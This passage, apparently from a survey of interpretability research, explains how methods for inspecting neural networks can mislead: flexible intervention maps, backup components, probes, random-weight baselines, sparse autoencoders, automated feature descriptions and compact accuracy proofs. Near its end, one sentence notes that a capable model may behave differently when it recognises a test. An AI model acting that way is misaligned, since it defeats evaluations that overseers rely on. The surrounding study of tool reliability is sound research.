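2. Each layer's activations contain enough information to recover the input exactly.
3. For each layer and each possible output, some activations would make the network give that output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

Suppose someone claims that a network adds three digits x, y and z by first computing x − z and then adding y + 2z. This algorithm is needlessly indirect, but it gives the right sum. The second condition means that the map can recover all three digits from the activations and compute x − z itself, whether or not the network ever does so. After a swap, the map can therefore compute what the claimed algorithm would return. The third condition means that it can then produce activations that make the network give this answer. The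 network passes the test because the map has carried out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

The second condition seems the most demanding, but the paper proves that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet it, if rounding is ignored. The paper also tests the result on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using an algorithm that decides who receives something by first checking the order in which two names appear. The two smallest models never learned this task, yet flexible maps made models of every size agree perfectly with the algorithm before any training, when their weights were random. The proof does not cover networks that fail at the task, so the problem is wider in practice than the proof shows.

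Linear maps produced near-perfect agreement only when the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained, which is a reason to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues think this restriction is reasonable if there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant information linearly. But researchers who try only linear maps can't use their results to check that assumption, and there is evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. Even with linear maps, agreement with the algorithm was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy, which suggests that these maps too were doing part of the task.

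Testing the map on unfamiliar cases is a better safeguard. When the test sentences contained only names that weren't in the map's training data, agreement dropped sharply, as one would expect if the map had memorised what to do with each name. This safeguard isn't complete, because the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names. Researchers also can't fit every algorithm in practice. In a task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, one algorithm never got much above 50% agreement, probably because even the flexible maps were too simple.

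The triviality result does not affect the previous section's test of the three-digit network, because that test swaps whole groups of units and leaves nothing for a map to compute.

### When the rest of the network compensates

Ablation, which means disabling a component, can be a misleading test of how much the component matters, as Wang and colleagues' backup heads showed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this problem in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

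The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output for another prompt and run the later layers on the result. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since damage to one layer should also harm the layers that depend on it.

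McGrath and colleagues found two reasons. When they disabled one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late layers that normally lower the score of the preferred answer also lowered it less. Both effects were strongest in the middle of the model, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. A layer that adds 10 to the score would therefore seem to add only 3.

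In the extreme case, one component supplies the whole output, and a backup does nothing until that component is disabled, then supplies the same output. Disabling the first component therefore doesn't change the output, so this test can't distinguish it from a component with no function. Measuring the first component's direct effect on the output would reveal the difference.

Both measures are valid. The direct effect is what a component contributes in the intact network, while ablation tests whether the network still works without it. McGrath and colleagues warn that important components may be especially likely to have backups. They don't know why networks develop these backups. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, but the developers of this model did not use it.

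### A microprocessor with a known answer

Trying a method on a system that people already understand helps show whether the method leads to correct explanations. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I computer. Computer science students learn that such a chip reads instructions from memory and carries them out with parts such as registers, which store numbers, and adders. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of the chip's 3,510 transistors and could record or alter any of them. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

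They first disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still displayed its first picture. All three games needed 1,560 of the transistors. Another 200 were each needed by exactly two games, and another 186 were each needed by only one. Disabling any of the others made no difference. No transistor is specialised for a game, so it would be wrong to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Each helps with a simple operation, such as addition, and testing other games would probably change which transistors only one game needs.

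Recording the chip's activity was similarly misleading. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording also tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another, a method neuroscientists use to infer influence. The test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, the part that holds results, but missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A third analysis summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, which are real signals but reveal little about how the chip processes information.

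Jonas and Kording urge caution about generalising from a chip to a brain. Trained networks also differ from the chip, in some ways that help the researcher. Jonas and Kording could not choose which operation the chip carried out, and they say that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled the program. Someone studying a network can choose two inputs that differ in a single respect and swap activations between them. None of the methods in the chip study did this, so their failure is little evidence about whether interchange interventions work.

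In other respects, the chip should be easier to understand than a trained network, because its engineers built it from separate parts with definite functions, which a trained network may not have. The methods failed even though a clear explanation of the chip existed. Jonas and Kording say that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip contained them. People who study a network often don't know which parts to look for.

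### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Engineers can correctly describe the chip in terms of transistors, logic gates, adders or instructions. These descriptions don't compete, because each summarises a more detailed one. Some rival explanations of networks may be related in the same way. In the exclusive-or network, anyone who knows how many inputs are on also knows whether at least one is on. The logical explanation is therefore a coarser version of the arithmetical one, and both can be true. Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations at different levels can coexist. But they held the level fixed in their experiments, so differences in level don't account for all the conflicts they found.

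They also consider the view that an explanation only has to be useful, for example by helping people predict or control a network, so it doesn't matter if other explanations are just as good. This is reasonable as long as the rival explanations agree on everything the user cares about. The Clock and the Pizza give the same sums, so someone who only wants sums doesn't need to know which one a network uses, but someone who wants to know how the network might fail does. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with one circle, its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on that difference.

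Researchers can also make narrower claims that don't require a unique explanation. He and colleagues worked out when a limited number of interventions can establish a claim about a mechanism. They consider all the mechanisms for which the claim would be false and find the one hardest to tell apart from the real mechanism. Let D be the average evidence one intervention provides against that mechanism when the researcher chooses interventions as well as possible. If D is zero, no number of interventions is enough. Otherwise, establishing the claim with an error probability of α takes at least ln(1/α)/D interventions on average. For α = 5% and D = 0.01, that is about 300 interventions.

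For example, the claim that some set of at most three heads carries the answer is true even if several such sets exist. He and colleagues tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and established 220 of them. This result is encouraging, but a claim about how many heads carry the answer does not explain how they compute it.

Deductive explanations aren't unique either. Physicists can base mechanics on one of two quantities, the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian. Méloux and colleagues cite the two resulting versions as theories that assume different basic entities but make the same predictions.

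This reply is right that a derivation doesn't have to be the only one. But physicists can derive the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics from each other, so they know that both make the same predictions. Nobody has shown this for the thousands of explanations that fit Méloux and colleagues' networks. Two of them could agree on all the test inputs and differ on others.

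## When both the network and the measuring tool are learned

Jonas and Kording could tell that their methods had failed on the microprocessor because they knew how the chip worked. A trained network has no design document, so a researcher who reports that an attention head copies names can't look up whether it is supposed to. Training also doesn't guarantee separable parts, because the loss is usually the same whether a network's functions are separate or thoroughly mixed.

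A finding about a trained network can also go out of date. Developers often train a network further for a new use, and Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, points out that they usually do nothing to keep the parameters close to their old values. An earlier error estimate may then no longer apply. He says that even one more training step could make it invalid if the model is very sensitive to details nobody understands. Most single steps probably do little harm, but a researcher doesn't know in advance how many are safe.

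New data can cause the same problem even when the weights stay fixed. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, cites evidence that networks with equally good test results can behave very differently in use. One reason is that a test set includes only some of the many kinds of rare case that occur in the world. A circuit that explains a network's behaviour on the test set may likewise fail to explain its behaviour on the cases the test set leaves out.

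These difficulties would matter less if researchers studied networks with fixed, well-understood instruments. But many of their instruments are also trained.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe can read information that the network never uses, as an earlier section explained. It can also learn the task itself. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell from a language model's activations whether each word is a noun, a verb or something else. Most words nearly always belong to the same class, so a large enough probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It would then score well just by recognising each word, even if the language model had learned nothing about grammar.

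John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. In a control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always be in class 7 and "eat" in class 31. The language model can't have learned these labels, because the researcher invented them, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them.

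Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In a hypothetical example, a large probe scores 95% on real word classes and 90% on random labels, while a simple one scores 94% and 60%. The simple probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 34 points instead of 5, so its result is much better evidence about the language model. A probe with low selectivity could have memorised the real task, but low selectivity doesn't show that it did.

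### The dead salmon

A researcher can also keep the probe and change the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to follow the photographs. Such an analysis tests many places separately, and if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests of pure noise will produce about 50 false alarms. The apparent response disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests. According to *Go Figure* (2025), many readers misunderstood the study because its only figure shows the result before the correction.

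*The Dead Salmons* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, after replacing all its weights with random ones. The random network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe trained on those activations also beat chance. The correlations were weak and would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests. A probe's success can be harder to dismiss, because random layers usually preserve a good deal of information about their input, and a word like "awful" is good evidence of a bad review. The probe can use that evidence even though the network has computed nothing useful.

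The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with chance:

1. Choose a score, such as the probe's accuracy, and measure it on the trained network.
2. Randomise the network's weights B times, and train and score a new probe each time.
3. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. If there are c of them, the p-value is (1 + c)/(B + 1).

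With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven of them match the trained network, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08, and the result fails the usual 5% test.

This changed the conclusions of some standard experiments. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but never significantly better than probes on the random networks. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random networks only in the middle layers. A third experiment used probes on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions of this model kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered the figure to about 38%.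 The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network. So this model seems to build some geographical information, but much of what a probe finds was already in the embeddings.

A test of this kind measures what the trained layers add to the input. It doesn't show whether the network uses what was already there, so the sentiment result isn't evidence that BERT ignores sentiment. A researcher who wants to know what one layer contributes can instead randomise only that layer. Even a highly significant result rules out only the random alternative, and several explanations may still fit the trained network equally well.

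### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to decide what to look for before they train a probe, but not before they train a sparse autoencoder. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has units, with each feature having its own direction in the space of activations and only a few features active at a time.

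A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for these directions. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z that consists mostly of zeros. Its decoder multiplies each entry zⱼ by a direction dⱼ and adds up the results to get an approximation x̂. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|.

The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises the use of many features, with λ setting the balance between them.

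Suppose a layer has two units and three features, whose directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. The three directions add up to zero, so when only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the autoencoder could describe the activations with strengths of 1, 0 and 0 or of 2, 1 and 1. Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is correct.

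The same penalty can also lead to the wrong one. Suppose the second and third features always occur together, each with a strength of 1. Their sum is a direction of length 1, so the autoencoder can describe the pair as one feature with a penalty of λ, instead of two with a total penalty of 2λ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that if two features always occur together, no method that only learns to reconstruct activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

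If an autoencoder discovers the features a network really uses, training it again from another random seed should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with two autoencoders of about 32,000 features each. Both were trained on the same layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, with the same data in the same order. They paired the features to maximize overall similarity, once by comparing encoders and once by comparing decoders. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and the cosine of the angle between the partners was at least 0.7 in both comparisons. This standard is lenient, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular. Even so, only 42% of the features were shared. For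 autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Meta's larger model Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

The share of features found in only one autoencoder fell slowly as more autoencoders were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but the most similar feature in another autoencoder was unrelated.

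So a feature that fails to recur isn't necessarily spurious. There may be many reasonable ways to divide up the activations, and each run finds some of them. But this makes it hard to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous, because a single run will miss many that another would find. Autoencoders trained with the penalty above were more consistent across runs than the newer TopK kind, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. The overlap between runs increased with longer training and decreased with larger autoencoders.

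### Explanations written by language models

Nobody can describe 131,000 features by hand, so researchers have a language model do it. The model reads passages of text in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "adverbs that express frequency". To score the description, researchers give it to a language model along with new passages. In one test, called detection, the model has to pick out the passages in which the feature is active. In another, called fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the model has to judge whether they are the words that activate the feature. In an older and more expensive test, the model predicts how active the feature is at each word, and researchers compare its predictions with the true values.

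In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether high scores are evidence that the network has learned something. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. The same language model wrote the descriptions and performed the fuzzing test. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. For the smallest, the random versions scored lower. Scores fell to near chance only when they fed a trained model new random numbers for each word, so that the same word had a different input each time it occurred.

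In random networks, features tended to respond to only one or a few words. A feature that is active only on the word "often" is easy to describe and recognise, so it scores well. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract, but the scores did not reflect this. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders find something in trained networks that they don't find in random ones, though they don't rule this out.

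These scores measure how well a description predicts when a feature is active, but explaining the network also requires knowing what the feature does. In the exclusive-or network, someone could describe perfectly when h₂ is active without knowing that it lowers the output.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and made the autoencoder partly random instead. In one version, the directions in the decoder kept their random starting values throughout training. In another, the encoder did, so that chance largely decided what would activate each feature. In a third, the decoder's directions could change, but only as long as their cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. The partly random versions did almost as well as normal autoencoders on the usual measures:

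| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting given concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise changes to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, so training can still change it a lot. But Korznikov and colleagues also observed that the directions in ordinary autoencoders stay close to where they started. They suspect this is the lazy training described earlier, in which features hardly move. If so, it would help explain why Paulo and Belrose's results depended so much on the seed.

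### Instruments and experts

Scientists rely on many instruments they don't fully understand. Duede asks whether their reasons for doing so also apply to deep learning, and distinguishes trust in instruments from trust in experts.

Some instruments work by a physical process. Radiation that enters a Geiger counter causes an electric charge whether or not the user knows why. Galileo kept improving his telescopes before anyone had an adequate theory of lenses. Users of such an instrument can test when it works and rely on it without understanding the process. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, apply a theory, and their users have to know when that theory holds.

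Trust in an expert depends on the reasons behind the expert's claim. In Duede's view, a physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician says it is true, but only if there is a good proof that other mathematicians can examine.

Duede argues that trained networks don't fit any of these cases. A network is a mathematical function, so its reliability doesn't come from a physical process. Nobody knows what principles its weights apply, and if it has reasons for its answers, nobody can examine them. He thinks scientists can still be justified in trusting networks, but on new grounds that philosophers have yet to work out, perhaps with the help of experiments on the networks themselves.

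Duede was writing about networks that scientists use to study the world, but his categories also help classify learned tools for studying networks. A linear probe is close to an instrument based on theory, because it computes a weighted sum and its user knows what such a sum can and can't detect. A sparse autoencoder is harder to classify. It rests on a clear principle, that activations are sums of a few directions, but Duede also requires knowing when the principle applies, and nobody knows that for large language models. A language model that describes features looks most like an expert, but its users can't examine its reasons.

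Interpretability researchers can test a learned tool's description of a feature even if the tool is opaque. Duede accepts that opacity doesn't matter when scientists can verify an output independently, and researchers can verify the description by switching off the feature and seeing whether the network's output changes as the description implies.

Scorzato explains why a tool's success rate is not enough. Scientists can calculate the size of an error if they know its statistical distribution. Other errors, which he calls systematic, come from problems like a wrong model or unrepresentative data. To estimate these, scientists need further assumptions, which data alone can't supply because infinitely many models fit any set of data. They therefore have to judge the assumptions, which is feasible when a theory makes few of them and uses the same ones for many different phenomena.

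Scorzato counts a trained network's parameters as assumptions unless someone can show that their details don't matter. By this count, a sparse autoencoder involves many assumptions. One with 131,072 features for a single layer of Llama 3 8B stores two lists of 4,096 numbers for each feature, or about 1.07 billion parameters in total. That is about an eighth of the number in the whole language model.

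Scorzato also considers using one network to check the predictions of another, but objects that the user then has to rely on two networks. Someone who reads an automatic description of a feature relies on an autoencoder and a language model to understand a third network. Scorzato acknowledges that physicists also test the laws of physics with instruments built on those laws, but he argues that they use the same few laws in very different fields. A mistake in optics would cause trouble in many unrelated experiments, while a mistake in an autoencoder might affect only the layer it was trained on.

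This is a good reason to check a learned tool's output before accepting it as a finding, but not a reason to stop using the tool. Scorzato does not object to using networks to find candidates that someone then checks by other means. For example, a sparse autoencoder can identify a direction that may matter, and researchers can then test it by intervening on the original network, without relying on the autoencoder's accuracy.

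### Known answers, new interventions and new seeds

Researchers can also test their tools on artificial cases where they know the answer. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and set the autoencoders to the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the true features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were thousands of times rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the rest found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

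So an autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well while learning the wrong features. The test was hard, with 32 features per dimension. In an easier test, Heap and colleagues found settings at which an autoencoder recovered the true features almost perfectly. In a real language model, though, nobody knows how many features there are, how many are active at once, or whether the activations are sums of features.

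Researchers can check circuit-finding methods on networks they already understand, because they wrote the weights by hand or used a compiler to produce them from a short program. *The Dead Salmons* describes a minimal case. Units A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is on. A researcher who tests a circuit by disabling everything outside it will accept A alone, B alone, or both, because each gives the right output. She knows that the network uses both units, so she can tell that this test is too weak. If she instead sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which an explanation that mentions only B fails to predict. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way.

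A method that fails on such a simple network is unlikely to be reliable on a larger one. Passing is weaker evidence, because people tend to build test networks with neat, separate parts, which a trained network may not have.

A researcher studying a trained network can set some interventions aside while she develops an explanation, then test whether the explanation predicts their results. This guards against explanations that merely fit the experiments she has already done. But a bad explanation can still pass if the new interventions closely resemble the old ones, as Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps did on new sentences with familiar names. A tool can also change a model's behaviour without having found the right features, since Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders changed behaviour as well as the trained ones did. And a capable model may behave differently when it recognises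 a test, so results from test inputs may not carry over to ordinary use.

Researchers can also expose accidents of training, in the network or in the tool, by repeating the work with new seeds. But if they kept only the features that recur, they would lose features like the one for Supreme Court citations. In Paulo and Belrose's nine autoencoders, the features found in every run tended to be the most frequently active, and the rarest tended to appear in only one run, though there were many exceptions. Someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour might therefore discard the feature she needs to find it.

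Runs may also agree for an uninteresting reason, such as a shared random seed. Balagansky and colleagues matched features between autoencoders trained on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, with good results. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the collection used for that work had started from the same seed, and they think the matches probably depend on this.

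## Proofs built from experimental findings

A researcher can test an explanation of a network by using it to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. She writes a program that calculates the bound from the network's weights and her explanation, and proves that the bound holds even if the explanation is wrong. If the explanation is right, the program can skip most of the computation needed to run the network on every input and still return a high bound, but if it is wrong, the bound will usually be low. A record of the program's run is a proof of the bound for this network, and the proof's length is proportional to the program's running time.

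Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed this method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), with funding from ARC. The method aims to prove how accurate a network is over all inputs, whereas most formal verification concerns a network's behaviour near a single input.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained a transformer to return the largest of four whole numbers, each from 0 to 63. It has one attention head, no ReLU units and about 8,300 parameters. They trained it from 151 random seeds, and its average accuracy was 99.92%.

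Experiments on one of these networks suggested a simple mechanism. The head attends more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. If a list contains 60 and 57, for example, 60 gets about 41 times as much attention as 57. The head then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to the attention they get. The order of the list hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. Measurements on the other networks were consistent with this account.

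A proof that ignores the mechanism requires running the network on all 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each further number in the list would multiply that total by more than 64. Gross and colleagues could do this for lists of at most four numbers.

The structure of the attention head allows a much shorter proof. Take the list 10, 25, 60, 40. Leaving position aside, the network must be right on this list if it is right on both 10, 10, 60, 40 and 25, 25, 60, 40. Each number in a list adds to or subtracts from the right answer's lead over a wrong one, and the network is right if the total is positive. The total for the original list is the average of the totals for the two simpler lists, so it is positive if both of theirs are. The program therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and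 one other. There are fewer than 90,000 such combinations, and for each the program assumes the worst possible order. It also multiplies the weight matrices once and reuses the results. It needs about 34 million operations, 4 million times fewer than before, and proves an accuracy of 95.3%.

A still shorter proof uses the finding that attention grows with the size of a number and barely depends on which number comes last. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the program can group them and treat each as if it did as much harm as the worst one. It then goes through pairs of numbers instead of triples. This takes about 2 million operations, but the proven accuracy falls to 70.2%.

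Such a figure also depends on how carefully the program handles the worst case. Suppose a total is the sum of A and B, which both depend on a number y. When y is 0, A is 5 and B is 0, and when y is 1, A is 0 and B is 5. The total is always 5, but a program that finds the lowest A and the lowest B separately and then adds them gets 0. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average of B for each y into A before looking for the minimum. Without this adjustment, the proof takes about as long but gives only 34.9%.

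They also tried replacing the table of attention scores with its one main pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next. The table below gives rounded averages for the main proofs. "Unexplained dimensions" are the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully if the structure used in the proof were exactly right. A proof that uses no structure needs 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million lists.

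| What the proof uses | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (runs every list) | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Structure of the attention head | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also groups small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also reduces attention to one pattern | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

Proofs that use more understanding are generally shorter, but they prove less because the explanation simplifies what the network does. At this size, approximating attention with one pattern saved no operations, but it let Gross and colleagues test whether a more accurate explanation gives a better bound. Across the 151 networks, proofs of the same kind tended to give better bounds when the main pattern was more dominant.

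The researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, apparently because they do not know how the network copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions. They learned a few details from the proofs, such as that the last number has little direct effect on the output, but they say they gained no qualitatively new insight.

### Errors that pile up

The proven accuracy is well below the true accuracy because a proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose a calculation contains 1,000 small errors, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3 in size. But if the signs are unknown, a proof has to allow for a total as large as 10.

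The problem gets worse when errors pass through several steps. The attention table is a product of several matrices, and Gross and colleagues tried to reduce computation by replacing each matrix with its main pattern before multiplying. Each replacement left a small error, but in the worst case these errors combine into one orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Multiplying the full matrices first avoids this but takes more operations.

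They call such errors structureless, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why these errors don't build up in a real network. They suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case, as in the heuristic estimates of Christiano and colleagues. The resulting figures would be much better, but would no longer be guarantees.

### Two explanations of how a network combines shuffles

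Researchers have also used compact proofs in a dispute about a network that combines shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and so 14,400 ordered pairs of shuffles. Given a pair, the network must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The order matters, because swapping the first two of the cards ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while swapping the last two first gives CAB. Each unit in the network's one hidden layer receives one number for each of the two shuffles, adds them and applies ReLU.

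In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argue that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can write each shuffle as a matrix so that the product of two matrices is the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them in the hidden layer. To score each possible answer, it multiplies the result by the inverse of that answer's matrix and adds up the diagonal. With the simplest matrices, which contain only zeros and ones, this sum counts the cards that stay in place. The right answer's inverse cancels the combined shuffle, so all five cards stay in place and the score is highest. The network they studied most closely used a 4 × 4 version of these matrices, plus a number recording whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps.

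They had good evidence. Scores of this form explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's own scores, and the loss fell by 70% when they kept only that part. They could also read the combined shuffle's 4 × 4 matrix from the hidden units almost exactly. Removing it raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. But the matrix accounted for only 11% of the variation in those units, and they treated the multiplication as a black box.

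The explanation of the modulo-113 network had a similar gap, which *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addressed. It describes the ReLU units as estimating the area under a curve, with each unit supplying one thin strip. The exact area is proportional to the Pizza algorithm's score for an answer.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the shuffle experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the even-or-odd number. They argue that a typical unit checks where one card ends up, such as whether card 1 ends up in position 5. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some position p, and the second moves the card in some position q to position 5, so card 1 ends up in position 5 exactly when p equals q. The unit might receive 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for the five values of p, and −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for the same values of q, so the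 two numbers add up to zero only when p equals q. A positive sum switches the unit on, which makes the network more likely to choose answers that put card 1 somewhere else. Units with the opposite signs cover the negative sums. The 25 combinations of card and position are enough to identify any shuffle. The shuffles that put card 1 in position 5 are an example of a coset.

Stander and colleagues also had good evidence for their explanation. When they deleted every unit that showed no such pattern, accuracy did not change in 126 of 128 networks. If the explanation was right, reversing the sign of the numbers for one shuffle should prevent them from cancelling, and when they tried this, accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both signs should make no difference, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, so that negative sums count as well, improved the network, as they expected.

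### A proof for each explanation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to turn these explanations into proofs about 100 networks of this kind. Their method has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the smallest lead the right answer can have in the idealised network.
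3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs of shuffles for which the lead is larger than this limit.

If the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network, and the real network's differences from it can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. A false explanation makes the idealised network differ more from the real one, so fewer pairs pass this test, but the guarantee still holds for those that do.

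The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. It requires the two numbers to cancel when p equals q, but doesn't specify how large their sum is otherwise. The proof therefore has to allow for the sum being nearly zero for other pairs too, which would make the unit useless. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the matrix explanation either, except by running every pair.

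They then found some structure that both teams had missed. With four cards instead of five, one can picture it as a tetrahedron, whose four corners trade places whenever someone shuffles the cards. For five cards, the figure has five corners and needs four dimensions. Write ρ(x) for the 4 × 4 matrix of a shuffle x. Each hidden unit has its own pair of corners, b and b′, and all units share one direction, a. For the inputs x and y, a possible answer z then gets the score

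−Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′),

where the dot is the usual product of two vectors and the sum covers all 25 pairs of corners. Since the matrices only make the corners trade places, relabelling the corners turns the score into

−Σ (b · ρ(g)b′) × ReLU(a · b − a · b′), with g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹.

Here x⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes x. When z is the right answer, g leaves every card in place, so the first bracket is b · b′. Terms in which b and b′ are the same corner vanish, because their ReLU is zero. Two different corners have a negative product (−¼ if each is at distance 1 from the centre), so all the other terms are positive or zero. When z is wrong, ρ(g) moves some corners onto others. The product for these pairs is 1 instead of −¼, which lowers the score.

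The score therefore depends only on how far z is from the right answer, not on x and y separately, so a single run of the idealised network covers all 14,400 pairs. The proof can be short because it then only has to compare the idealised network with the real one. It took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for running every pair, and the saving should grow with the number of possible shuffles.

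The average bound was 50.4%, but about half of the networks had bounds close to 100% and most of the others had bounds of 0%. Wu and colleagues found no departure from their explanation in 55 of the networks, and the bounds for these averaged 91.7%.

Both earlier teams had described individual units correctly, but neither had worked out how the units combine. Wu and colleagues prove that a unit whose numbers fit both descriptions must have the form b · ρ(x)a. The new explanation also accounts for a puzzling result in *A Toy Model of Universality*, where the networks could have used either of two kinds of 4 × 4 matrix but learned one much more often. The more common kind needs a figure with 5 corners and therefore at least 25 units, while the other needs 10 corners and at least 100 units.

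### What the experiments missed and what the proof could not find

The interventions by Stander and colleagues could not have settled the dispute, because a network that worked in another way could also pass them. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the numbers have no cosets of the required kind, so the coset explanation cannot be true of these networks. The results were still similar. Reversing one sign reduced accuracy to 0%, reversing both left it above 99%, and the absolute value again lowered the loss. The interventions were nevertheless a fair test of the coset explanation, since they could have refuted it.

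The failed proofs also revealed important differences among the networks that the earlier descriptions did not capture. All 100 networks fit both descriptions, but when Wu and colleagues examined the ones with poor bounds, they found that in many of them the direction a varied from unit to unit or some pairs of corners were missing. They do not fully understand how these networks work.

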